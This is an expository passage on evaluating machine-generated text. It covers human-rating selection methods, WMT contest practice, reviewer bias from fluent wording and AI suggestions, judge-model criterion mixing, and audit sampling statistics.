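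The final prompt for quantities scored 100% on the 16 questions but 88.7% on the larger sample. This gap isn't surprising, because if 88.7% of questions are valid, a sample of 16 will contain no invalid ones about 15% of the time, and more often if someone tries several prompts and keeps the best. For negation, the final figure was 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the questions broke at least one rule even though all had passed the automatic checks.

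The generated texts had problems other than validity. Gill and colleagues also had language researchers compare edited passages. The researchers generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones because the model's edits followed the instructions better. But the generated versions were easier for language models, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. Checking only whether an item follows the rules will not reveal these differences.

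Texts written to fit a label may be easy to score because they express the label too clearly. For *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote sentences to match assigned levels of dominance and warmth, from −5 to 5. The researchers noticed that these sentences showed personality traits clearly, whereas real conversations are full of replies such as "Okay" that show very little. They trained their scoring models on the generated sentences but tested them on 109 more realistic messages that three psychology experts had rated. Using the experts' limited time on the test set was sensible because errors there directly affect the reported result.

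People can cover more generated items by checking the patterns used to produce them. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), two researchers each read 100 model-written story templates, which together produce 2,500 test items, and judged whether the story followed the assigned structure. However, one bad template can spoil 25 items. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), the model is prompted to write one "gold standard" question with a positive and a negative response, then use it as the pattern for 120 more. If the first question misrepresents the concept, the others may repeat the mistake, so the first question is the best one to check if a person can read only one item.

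### When nearly every text is fluent

The test sentences in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, whose raters almost always agreed to within a point, show why fluency scores are of little use for text like this. The dataset has 400 pairs of sentences, written with help from Google's Gemini, about whether an unfinished action implies a finished one. "The boy was running" implies that he ran, but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" doesn't imply that he built one. Three native speakers rated the sentences from 1 to 5:

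| | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.63 | 0.49 |
| Fluency | 4.53 | 0.56 |
| Clear meaning | 4.46 | 0.58 |

If these standard deviations describe individual ratings, more than 99% of the grammar ratings and about 97% of the fluency ratings must have been 4 or 5. The researchers didn't report correlations between the raters, reasoning that a correlation needs some variation to be meaningful.

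Two raters' scores correlate less when the sentences vary less in quality, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose each rating is the sentence's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a mixed batch where true quality has a standard deviation of 1.2, the two raters' scores would have a correlation of 0.85. In a batch of uniformly good sentences, where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation would be 0.14. The ratings in the second batch would have a standard deviation of 0.54, close to the published figure for fluency.

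The same limit applies to the correlation between an automatic score and human ratings, and it makes triage by fluency almost pointless. Sorting a queue by one rater's grammar scores would put the fours before the fives, with no order within either group. A score based on a language model's probabilities would always produce an order because it has many decimal places. But if the sentences hardly differ in fluency, that order will mostly reflect other things, such as their length or how rare their words are.

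High ratings also don't show that the labels are correct, because nobody asked the raters whether one sentence followed from the other. The labels come from linguistic theory, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary readers might disagree with some of them. For example, the dataset lists "cook" as a verb for which "was cooking" implies "cooked". That holds for "The chef was cooking", but "The chef was cooking a stew" doesn't imply that the chef cooked a stew, because the chef may never have finished it. Both sentences would get full marks for grammar and fluency, so a reviewer has to read each sentence pair with its label to tell whether the label is right.

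## Choosing which translations and summaries people rate

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs an annual contest that ranks dozens of translation systems by human ratings. Rating every translation costs too much, so organisers of such evaluations usually have people rate a random part of the test set. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, use automatic scores to choose that part instead. Within a given budget, they try to pick the items whose human ratings would give a ranking closest to the one from rating the whole test set.

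When items are chosen to help rank systems, raters can miss many errors. If every system mistranslates a sentence in the same way, rating that sentence doesn't help rank them, so it can be left out even though the mistake affects users of every system.

### Five ways to choose

An item is a source text together with every system's output for it. An automatic score, which translation researchers call a metric, rates each output. Write $s_m$ for the metric's score for system $m$ on an item, $\bar{s}$ for the average over all systems and $M$ for the number of systems. Zouhar and colleagues compared five ways of deciding which items people should rate first:

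- Lowest average: the items with the lowest $\bar{s}$, which are presumably the hardest.
- Highest variance: the items with the largest $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (s_m-\bar{s})^2$, where the systems' scores differ most.
- Agreement: the items on which the metric ranks the systems most nearly as it does over the whole test set, measured by a rank correlation.
- Diversity: the items whose outputs are least alike, measured by the average similarity of their embeddings. This needs no metric.
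- Item response theory: a method from educational testing that treats systems as students and items as exam questions. It fits the following curve to the metric's scores:

$$\hat{s}_m=\frac{c}{1+e^{-a(\theta_m-b)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the highest score any system can get on it, and $a$ is how sharply it separates systems of similar ability. The researchers chose the items with the highest $a\times b$, which are hard and separate systems well. Choosing items by $a$ or $b$ alone did not work well.

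In this invented example, a metric has scored three systems on three items from 0 to 100:

| Item | System A | System B | System C | Average | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 0.7 | −1 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 267 | 1 |
| 3 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 94 | 0.7 | 1 |

Over all three items, A comes first with 205 points, then B with 185 and C with 165. Choosing the item with the lowest average gives people item 1, where all three translations are about equally bad, so any ranking of them would be mostly chance. Item 2 has by far the highest variance and separates the systems clearly. Items 2 and 3 score equally on agreement because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, although people could hardly tell the three translations of item 3 apart.

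For someone looking for bad translations, item 1 is the best choice, since it contains three of them.

### How many ratings selection saves

To test the selectors, the researchers needed items that people had already rated in full. They took nine language pairs from the 2023 WMT contest, used each selector to pick 5% to 50% of the items, and compared the results with 100 random draws. The metric was MetricX-23, a model trained on human ratings.

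They judged each subset by its "soft pairwise accuracy". For every pair of systems, they tested whether one was significantly better than the other, once with all the human ratings and once with only those in the subset. The accuracy is the average over all pairs of

$$1-|p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{subset}}|$$

where the two $p$ are the p-values from the tests. If the full ratings give 0.02 and the subset gives 0.30, the pair counts as 0.72. A subset that left every comparison at 0.5 would still score at least 50%, so the usable range is narrower than it looks.

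The table also gives the number of items each selector needed, as a percentage of the number of random items that gave the same accuracy:

| Selector | Accuracy, translation | Items needed, translation | Items needed, source text only | Items needed, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest average | 92.6% | 85.0% | 106.9% | 73.7% |
| Highest variance | 93.0% | 81.0% | 97.2% | 82.8% |
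| Agreement | 93.4% | 71.4% | 90.1% | 70.6% |
| Diversity | 93.0% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 88.7% |
| Item response theory | 92.6% | 87.2% | 91.5% | 99.5% |

No method for choosing which items people rate improved accuracy over random choice by more than two percentage points. The percentage of ratings saved is larger because accuracy rises slowly as people rate more items, so random choice can need many more ratings to match a small gain.

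The calculation shows that choosing items by agreement takes about 70% as many items as a random subset to get the same result. That random subset was at most half of the test set, so the calculation doesn't support the broader claim in the abstract that about 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it. A team that planned to rate 400 random items could expect about the same accuracy from 286 items chosen by agreement, which would save about 1,370 ratings with 12 systems. The 286 items would not necessarily reproduce the full ranking, since the 400 random items might not have done so either.

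The paper also calls diversity the best selector for translation, although selecting by agreement took fewer items. Diversity came first only when the researchers had to choose texts before any system had translated them. In that case, they trained a model on earlier contests to predict each selector's values from the source text. With these predictions, choosing the texts with the lowest predicted average was worse than choosing at random.

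These are averages, and selection sometimes fails. For English to Chinese in 2024, all five selectors were less accurate (84.3% to 87.3%) than random draws (87.9%). Selection by metric only matched random draws or did worse when the metric was BLEU or chrF, which counts shared character sequences. When human ratings replaced the metric's scores, agreement reached 96.2%. Nobody has those ratings before the evaluation, but the result suggests that better metrics would make this selector more useful.

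Hard items also tend to take longer to rate, so cutting the number of items may not cut rating time by the same proportion. When the researchers chose items to fit a budget of estimated rating time, which favours short texts, random choice reached 93.9%, more than any selector had achieved without the time estimate. The selectors reached only 94.4% to 94.8% with it. Favouring short texts therefore improved on plain random choice more than any selector had. However, the time estimate was rough, with a correlation of only 0.24 with real rating times.

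Ratings on selected items also give a poor estimate of how good the systems are. A system's average rating typically differed from its full-set average by 0.008 on random subsets and by 0.028 to 0.055 on selected ones. The gap was largest for the lowest-average selector, which picks items that systems do badly on. A team that wants to know how often a system makes mistakes needs to choose items at random or correct for how it chose them.

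### Summaries

For summaries, Zouhar and colleagues used SummEval, a dataset in which people rated summaries of 100 articles for relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency. The number of systems is 17 in the paper's main text but 11 in its appendix. The metric was G-Eval, a judge model, and the subsets covered 25% to 75% of the articles.

Agreement again needed the fewest articles, 70.6% as many as random selection. Its accuracy for fluency was 94.1%, compared with 90.2% for random selection, but for coherence the gain was only 0.3 points. The other selectors ranked differently than they had on translation. Lowest average rose from among the weakest to second, while item response theory needed almost as many articles as random selection.

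With only 100 articles from one dataset, much of this reordering could be chance. Half of the set is 50 articles, so a 30% saving is about 15 articles. The evidence that agreement works well is more convincing, because agreement came first on both tasks.

### Errors that the selector hides

Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide a metric's mistakes. If a system does badly on a certain kind of text and the metric doesn't detect it, those texts look fine and people never rate them. The researchers expect this mainly with the lowest-average selector but think the others could have similar problems.

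Suppose three systems translate an unfavourable review, and one of them drops the word "not". If the metric gives all three translations about 90, the item has a high average and hardly any variance, so selecting items by low average or high variance will miss it. Selecting for diversity may miss it too, because a sentence and its negation often have nearly identical embeddings, as Cao found.

People had rated everything in the past contests, so tests on those contests include the effect on the ranking of errors the metric misses. The tests can't show what happens when a new system makes errors that the metric misses unusually often. This risk is growing because developers now use metrics to train their systems. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn that developers can keep improving a metric's score and draw false conclusions about quality. They also found that 55 of 82 papers on translation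 models from a major 2025 conference reported no human evaluation.

### What translation metrics miss

Translation researchers use "adequacy" to mean that a translation keeps the meaning of its source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that someone who reads a fluent translation without the source may be unable to tell that it omits content, changes a name or reverses a relation.

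Even metrics that use the source or a human translation miss some of these errors. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that metrics detected omissions and meaning-changing substitutions inconsistently. MetricX-24, a successor to the metric that Zouhar and colleagues used, did best but had the same kind of gaps. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that metrics agreed with human ratings in most cases, including when a translation had the opposite meaning. But when a system mistranslated only the key word of a sentence, the metrics often gave a much higher score than people did.

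These errors matter more as systems improve and obvious failures become rare. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) used a checklist to test whether translated messages achieved their purpose. Depending on the metric, 10.3% to 12.2% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations scored in the top quarter passed at most 60% of the checklist, while 62.0% to 69.6% of those in the bottom quarter passed at least 90%. If people read only the bottom quarter, they would spend most of their time on good translations and miss serious problems in at least a tenth of the top quarter. A judge model applied the checklist, so the percentages aren't human verdicts.

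In the 2025 WMT contest for metrics, specially built tests also showed that metrics could give good scores to fluent text with irrelevant content (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Language models were the best at ranking systems, but they did worse than older metrics such as BERTScore and chrF at scoring single passages. The organisers had people rate only the inputs whose translations differed most by chrF. This may partly explain the result, since those translations had clearly different chrF scores.

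Some developers have responded by replacing the metrics or judging adequacy and fluency separately. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that MetricX and another trained metric, xCOMET, no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Cohere's researchers instead have GPT-5.6 Sol judge adequacy and fluency, each on its own. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also checks the two in separate passes. Its instructions for the accuracy pass describe literal translations that "read fine", such as Spanish "flanco" for English "flank", as the errors most often missed.

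### Selection at WMT

WMT used automatic selection at three stages of its 2025 contest, which Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. First, a model predicted from the source text how hard each document would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest news, speech and social media texts. Zouhar and colleagues had found selection by predicted difficulty worse than random selection for ranking systems, but the organisers wanted a harder test. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), which introduced the method, had found the 2024 test set too easy, with the top systems making barely any errors from English to Spanish.

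After the systems had translated the texts, WMT had people rate only the half of the inputs with the most diverse translations. It followed Zouhar and colleagues' method, except that it measured diversity with chrF. In Zouhar and colleagues' tests, the chrF version had an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 93.0% for embeddings and 91.6% for random selection, so it probably improved the ranking only slightly.

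The organisers also used automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate, usually about 18 for each language pair. They favoured small open models for some of the places and filled the rest by score. For systems that were not chosen, the automatic rank was the official result.

This was the riskiest use of the scores. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically in all but one language pair, but human ratings often put it well below the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be because its developers had trained it with scores from related metrics. The results for Egyptian Arabic were far worse:

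| System | Automatic rank (1 is best) | Human rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| CommandA | 8.6 | 74.0 |

Human raters judged the four systems with the best automatic scores almost worthless. According to the organisers, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that metrics are likely to miss unless the expected variety is specified. Raters discovered the problem because the affected systems had automatic scores high enough to qualify for human rating. Another 19 systems got no human ratings, and at least one of them could have been good.

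The plan for the 2026 contest states that people will rate every system except obviously broken ones, and that the organisers will no longer use automatic scores to decide which weak systems to drop (WMT, 2026). Raters compare several translations side by side. Weaker systems gradually get fewer ratings, according to the instructions for a related task (WMT, 2026). The organisers seem to have carried out the plan, since the references in *Hy-MT3* (2026) give the findings paper's subtitle as "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

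Pearmut, the rating software for the 2026 contest, has a feature of this kind. It mostly assigns translations from the systems that are doing best so far and occasionally picks others at random. If human ratings decide which systems are doing best, a metric that fails to detect the wrong kind of Arabic can't stop raters from seeing a good system's translations. But a system that does badly in its first few ratings will get few more, so there will be less evidence about what kinds of mistakes it makes.

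## How fluent wording and machine suggestions affect reviewers

Most of the comparisons so far have treated reviewers' verdicts as correct and looked for mistakes in the scores. Reviewers make mistakes too, and human review adds much less if they miss the same faults as the score. Suppose a score misses 40% of the faulty texts and a reviewer misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 12% of the faulty texts get past both. If the reviewer misses only texts that the score also missed, 30% get past both.

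Reviewers can make the same mistakes as an automated score. Fluent or confident wording may raise a faulty text's score and also make the text look sound to reviewers. Developers also often show reviewers the score or a suggested label before the reviewers decide, which can influence their decisions.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They had five language models answer how-to questions, summarise news and write product descriptions. For some texts, a hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain. For others, it told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers checked 1,500 texts for a list of errors and were free to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, as their instructions suggested. The researchers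 carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. These are the shares of texts with errors, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowd | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

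Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Judging by their percentages, the researchers probably checked only about 50 to 60 texts per instruction, so the true error rates may not differ between the styles. If they don't, crowd workers should have reported factual errors at equal rates, but they reported three times as many in cautious texts as in assertive ones. They reported factual errors at similar rates in texts with simple and complex language (5.1% and 4.4%).

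The researchers had written the hidden instructions and could probably recognise the styles, which may have affected their own verdicts. For the crowd's verdicts, they mostly took the majority answer of four people, which works badly for errors that most readers overlook. If each reader has an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one of four will notice it 59% of the time, but three or more will notice it only 3% of the time.

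In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some responses that a model had written for a different request. These responses were off topic but no less factually accurate, yet the workers reported more factual errors and more internal contradictions in them. Reviewers who form a bad impression for one reason apparently find other faults too, and a good impression may have the opposite effect.

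The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of chatbots from late 2025, found the same tendency: evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from Gemini responses (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The workers could search the web, but their individual verdicts on accuracy were right only 75.1% of the time. That experiment didn't vary the wording, so it can't show how many of the mistakes fluency caused.

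### Marking each kind of error separately

One remedy is to make reviewers point to specific faults instead of rating a text as a whole. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, designed a procedure called Scarecrow that does this. Workers must first take a paid training course and score at least 90 out of 100 on its test. They then read a paragraph without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. For each problem, they select the smallest stretch of text that contains it, choose one of ten error types, rate the severity from 1 to 3 and explain what is wrong.

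The ten types fall into three groups:

- Language errors: grammar and usage, departing from the prompt, repetition, self-contradiction and incoherence.
- Factual errors: bad arithmetic, false facts and violations of common sense.
- Reader issues: technical jargon and claims that the reader would need to look up.

Reasoning errors have no separate group. Self-contradictions count as language errors, and implausible claims as factual errors. The "needs Google" type is especially useful for fluent text because it lets readers record that a claim is unverified. In a yes-or-no check, readers who haven't looked the claim up are likely to let it pass.

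Ten workers marked each paragraph, because individual workers missed most of the problems. Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks with those of the other nine:

| Error type | Marked words that others also marked | Words marked by others that the worker found |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 88% | 35% |
| Departing from the prompt | 88% | 31% |
| Bad arithmetic | 72% | 14% |
| Self-contradiction | 51% | 9% |
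| Grammar and usage | 30% | 4% |
| False facts | 22% | 3% |
| Violations of common sense | 17% | 2% |

The researchers' description of the workers as precise but likely to miss errors holds for repetition. But when a worker marked a false fact, the other nine usually hadn't. Some of these marks may be mistakes. Others may point to real errors that only one reader in ten knew enough to spot, and a majority vote would discard them.

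The models were GPT-3 and its predecessors, so the error rates are out of date, but the procedure doesn't depend on those models. It is expensive, though, since at $3.50 per worker, ten readings of a single paragraph cost $35.

### Translations with the errors already marked

Since finding errors takes so much of a reviewer's time, developers have tried letting a model look first. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark suspected errors in German translations from the 2023 WMT contest, using a prompt called GEMBA. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks and gave each segment, usually a sentence, a score from 0 to 100. The results below compare them with annotators who started from unmarked translations:

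| | Unmarked | Marked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but this figure counts every machine mark the annotators left in place, and GPT-4 alone had marked 1.51 errors per segment. The time per segment, which is what a team pays for, fell by only 10%.

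Higher agreement is also hard to interpret, because people who start from the same marks will tend to agree whether the marks are right or wrong. The researchers accept that this affects agreement on the marks but not on the scores, which the annotators chose themselves. Yet the marks probably influenced the scores too, since assisted scores were five points lower on average. Expert ratings collected separately for the contest provide better evidence. Assisted scores correlated with these at 0.29 and unassisted scores at 0.24, so the marks seem to have helped a little.

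The researchers also measured how well a small sample of segments reproduced each method's own ranking of the translation systems. A method can do well on this measure by making the same mistake every time. With ten segments, assisted review ordered 84.4% of the pairs of systems the same way as its own ranking, compared with 81.9% for unassisted review and 85.7% for GPT-4's marks without any human review.

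### Tests for over-reliance

In one of several checks for over-reliance, Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators changed about as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't become less careful with practice. They may still have relied on the marks too much from the start.

The researchers also damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. For example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Assisted annotators marked the damaged words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted annotators. But they scored the damaged version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted annotators. Assisted annotators accepted 84% of the machine's marks just before seeing a damaged translation and 73% just after. Unless the surrounding texts differed in quality, they had been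 accepting some marks that they would have rejected when more suspicious.

The researchers conclude that over-reliance was low. Their damaged translations test whether people notice an obvious error that the machine missed, which is easier than noticing a plausible mistranslation. The damaged translations don't test whether people reject the machine's marks on correct words. The researchers also warn of a possible bias, because a GPT-4 translation system came first in the rankings from both GPT-4's marks and the assisted annotators.

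In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) marked random words as major errors in places where three earlier annotators had found nothing wrong. Professional translators then reviewed these false marks without knowing where they came from. On average, they left 12.8% unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. One translator left 78.8%. A machine's real marking mistakes are probably harder to reject than random ones, but a team could use the same test to find reviewers who accept almost anything.

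Machine marks still improved the reviews. Riley and colleagues compared reviews against a standard set of marks that people had made and then revised without machine help. Translators who started from machine marks generally came closer to this standard than those who started from nothing, and they took 2% to 12% less time. They also marked roughly two new errors for every one the machine had marked. People who reviewed their own earlier marks added 30% to 41% more error marks, so a second look helps even without a machine.

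### Suggested labels

Reviewers may follow suggestions more closely when the right answer is a matter of interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers assign themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, to quotes from community discussions. Five people labelled each quote. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to 81–87%, depending on how the labels were displayed. People didn't work faster with suggestions, although they also had to spend time rating them.

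These themes have no certain right answers, so the suggestions may have improved some labels. But the assisted labels could no longer be used to evaluate GPT-4. When Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 against them, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers hadn't changed. The assisted labels would also have changed conclusions about the discussions. For example, the theme "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19.

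In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task with definite answers. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which figures count.

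Every participant saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these errors people would have caught without them. Some of the mistakes clearly didn't come from deference to the AI. For one company, the suggested figure was correct under a rule that people found difficult, and only 21% accepted it.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did, including fewer wrong ones. A review form should therefore make it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

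Suggestions can also save time. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a study with eight participants, suggestions from a language model cut the time for labelling opinions in a text from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds per example.

The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues show that the kind of help matters. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of these, while unassisted individuals were right 69.3% of the time.

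Showing people only the search results and quotes raised their accuracy to 73.3%. This helped when the AI's verdict, which they didn't see, was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unassisted reviewers when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, despite repeated on-screen warnings that the information could mislead people.

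The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Using the human majority's verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% when reviewers had no assistance and 91.3% when they saw evidence. Practice may explain part of the gain from evidence, because the assisted ratings came later and people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a still later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% with practised reviewers who had no assistance. Evidence no longer gave practised reviewers a significant benefit, and the AI's full output made them less accurate.

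### Judge models mix up criteria

A judge model could in theory avoid the human habit of letting one impression colour every answer. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by making 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, each meant to damage one aspect of quality. They had GPT-3.5 score the texts before and after on a five-point scale. These are some of the average drops:

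| Edit | Grammar score | Fluency score | Score for not contradicting the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.22 |
| Several facts changed | 2.78 | 2.80 | 3.68 |
| One statement negated | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Spelling mistakes lowered a text's score for agreement with its source twice as much as adding or removing a "not" did, although only the negation contradicted the source. If reviewers read the lowest-scoring texts first, they would tend to see accurate summaries with typing errors before fluent summaries with a negation error. Conversely, changing several facts lowered a text's grammar score by almost three points.

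GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended damage but even worse at ignoring unrelated faults. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. Hu and colleagues also tried having the model list relevant errors first or check its own evaluation, but neither solved the problem.

These models are old, and newer ones may separate criteria better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve judge models with trained people who had scored student essays on several qualities. It measured how closely a rater's scores for different qualities moved together after allowing for differences between the essays. The models mixed criteria too, but usually less than the people did. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for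 the people.

### Keeping the judgements separate

The most direct protection is to hide the score and any suggested label until the reviewer has decided. The program should also shuffle the texts within each batch, because reviewers who know that the queue starts with the worst texts can guess a text's rough score from its position.

Judge models also need protection from the influence of earlier labels. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 labelled 219 commercial messages with 76.3% accuracy, which fell to 68.5% when its prompt included a wrong earlier label. On another 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the old label and 11.3% after seeing it.

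Hiding an automated judge's outputs from human annotators can change how accurate the judge appears, but the effect is often hard to isolate. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a follow-up check with the judge's outputs hidden gave very different results from an earlier check, with a precision of only 0.46. However, the annotators had briefer instructions than the judge and agreed poorly with one another.

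Reviewers can still benefit from a model's suggestion if they label the text first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement, and an expert later settled disagreements. Judged against the expert's labels, the annotators were usually right when they assigned a label but often missed about half of the cases where it applied. This figure covers only texts on which people and models disagreed, so the miss rate for all texts is probably lower. The method also can't reveal mistakes that the annotator and the model share, because these produce no disagreement.

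*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows the reviewer two models' conflicting answers instead of one suggestion. Jain and colleagues similarly showed people arguments for both verdicts. People didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than without help.

Asking about one criterion at a time addresses the mixing of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate request for each criterion as its main method for language models. Prompts can also state what to ignore. The fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells the judge not to penalise false claims, although the results from Hu and colleagues are a reason to check whether a model follows such instructions.

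Asking people separate questions on the same form may not keep their answers independent. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked a text for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than other people's ratings did. Giving each question to a different person is safer. For "I do like the movie", one person would judge the English, a second would choose a label without seeing "negative", and a third would compare the sentence with the original. This takes three readings per text, so a team with time for 2,000 readings could cover only about 670 texts. The team may have to save the full procedure for the sample it uses to validate a score, and ask only for the label elsewhere.

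## Estimating the errors in text that nobody reviewed

A team that reads the worst-scoring texts learns how many of them are faulty. It can't infer from this how many of the others are faulty, because it chose the texts it read for being unlike the rest.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, published counts that show the problem. They collected 10,000 human judgements of machine-written news summaries and answers to questions, and also scored the texts automatically. Suppose a team had read only the texts that scored below 0.5:

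| | Texts in the queue | Faulty | Texts left unread | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 562 | 272 (48%) | 1,438 | 360 (25%) |
| Answers | 1,151 | 336 (29%) | 304 | 19 (6%) |

For summaries, the score is the embedding similarity to a human-written summary, and "faulty" means that workers had to rewrite much of the text. For answers, the score is a version of ROUGE, and "faulty" means incorrect. The fault rate outside the queue was about half the rate inside it for summaries and about a fifth for answers, so a team couldn't use a fixed ratio to estimate one rate from the other. A team that reviewed only the queue would also have missed more than half of all the faults in the summaries.

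Some wrong answers that nobody reviewed scored well because the reference answer was wrong too. For example, two systems were asked when in pregnancy one can feel a fetus move. Both answered "37 to 41 weeks", which matched the incorrect reference exactly.

### Audit samples

To find out what the queue missed, people have to read a random sample of the texts outside it. In the earlier example with 8,000 unread texts, the team couldn't tell whether 50 or 500 had wrong labels. A random sample of 300 would contain about 2 wrong labels if the total were 50, and about 19 if it were 500.

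If reviewers find no errors in 300 random texts, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 texts without errors is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. In general, if reviewers find no errors in $n$ random texts, the upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, so they would need to read about 3,000 texts without finding an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%. One error in 300 texts raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

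The bound assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they overlook 30% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 only shows that the true rate is below about 1.4%.

It also assumes that the team takes one sample and accepts the result. A team that draws a new sample whenever it finds an error will eventually get a clean one. If the true error rate is 1%, the team has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean sample in five tries. Stopping an audit as soon as the numbers look good causes a similar problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops confidence intervals that remain valid even when an audit is stopped this way.

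An audit describes only the set of texts that the team sampled. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), three language models relabelled existing data, and a person then checked 500 random items. These seem to have come from the items where the models' labels differed from the original. If so, the check shows how often the models flagged a correct label, but not how many wrong labels they missed.

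### Weighting by the chance of selection

A team can combine its queue and its audit into one estimate if it knows how likely each text was to be read. Suppose a score marks 200 of 1,000 texts as doubtful. Reviewers read a random half of these and a random 5% of the other 800:

| | Texts | Chance of selection | Texts read | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
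| Doubtful | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Other | 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

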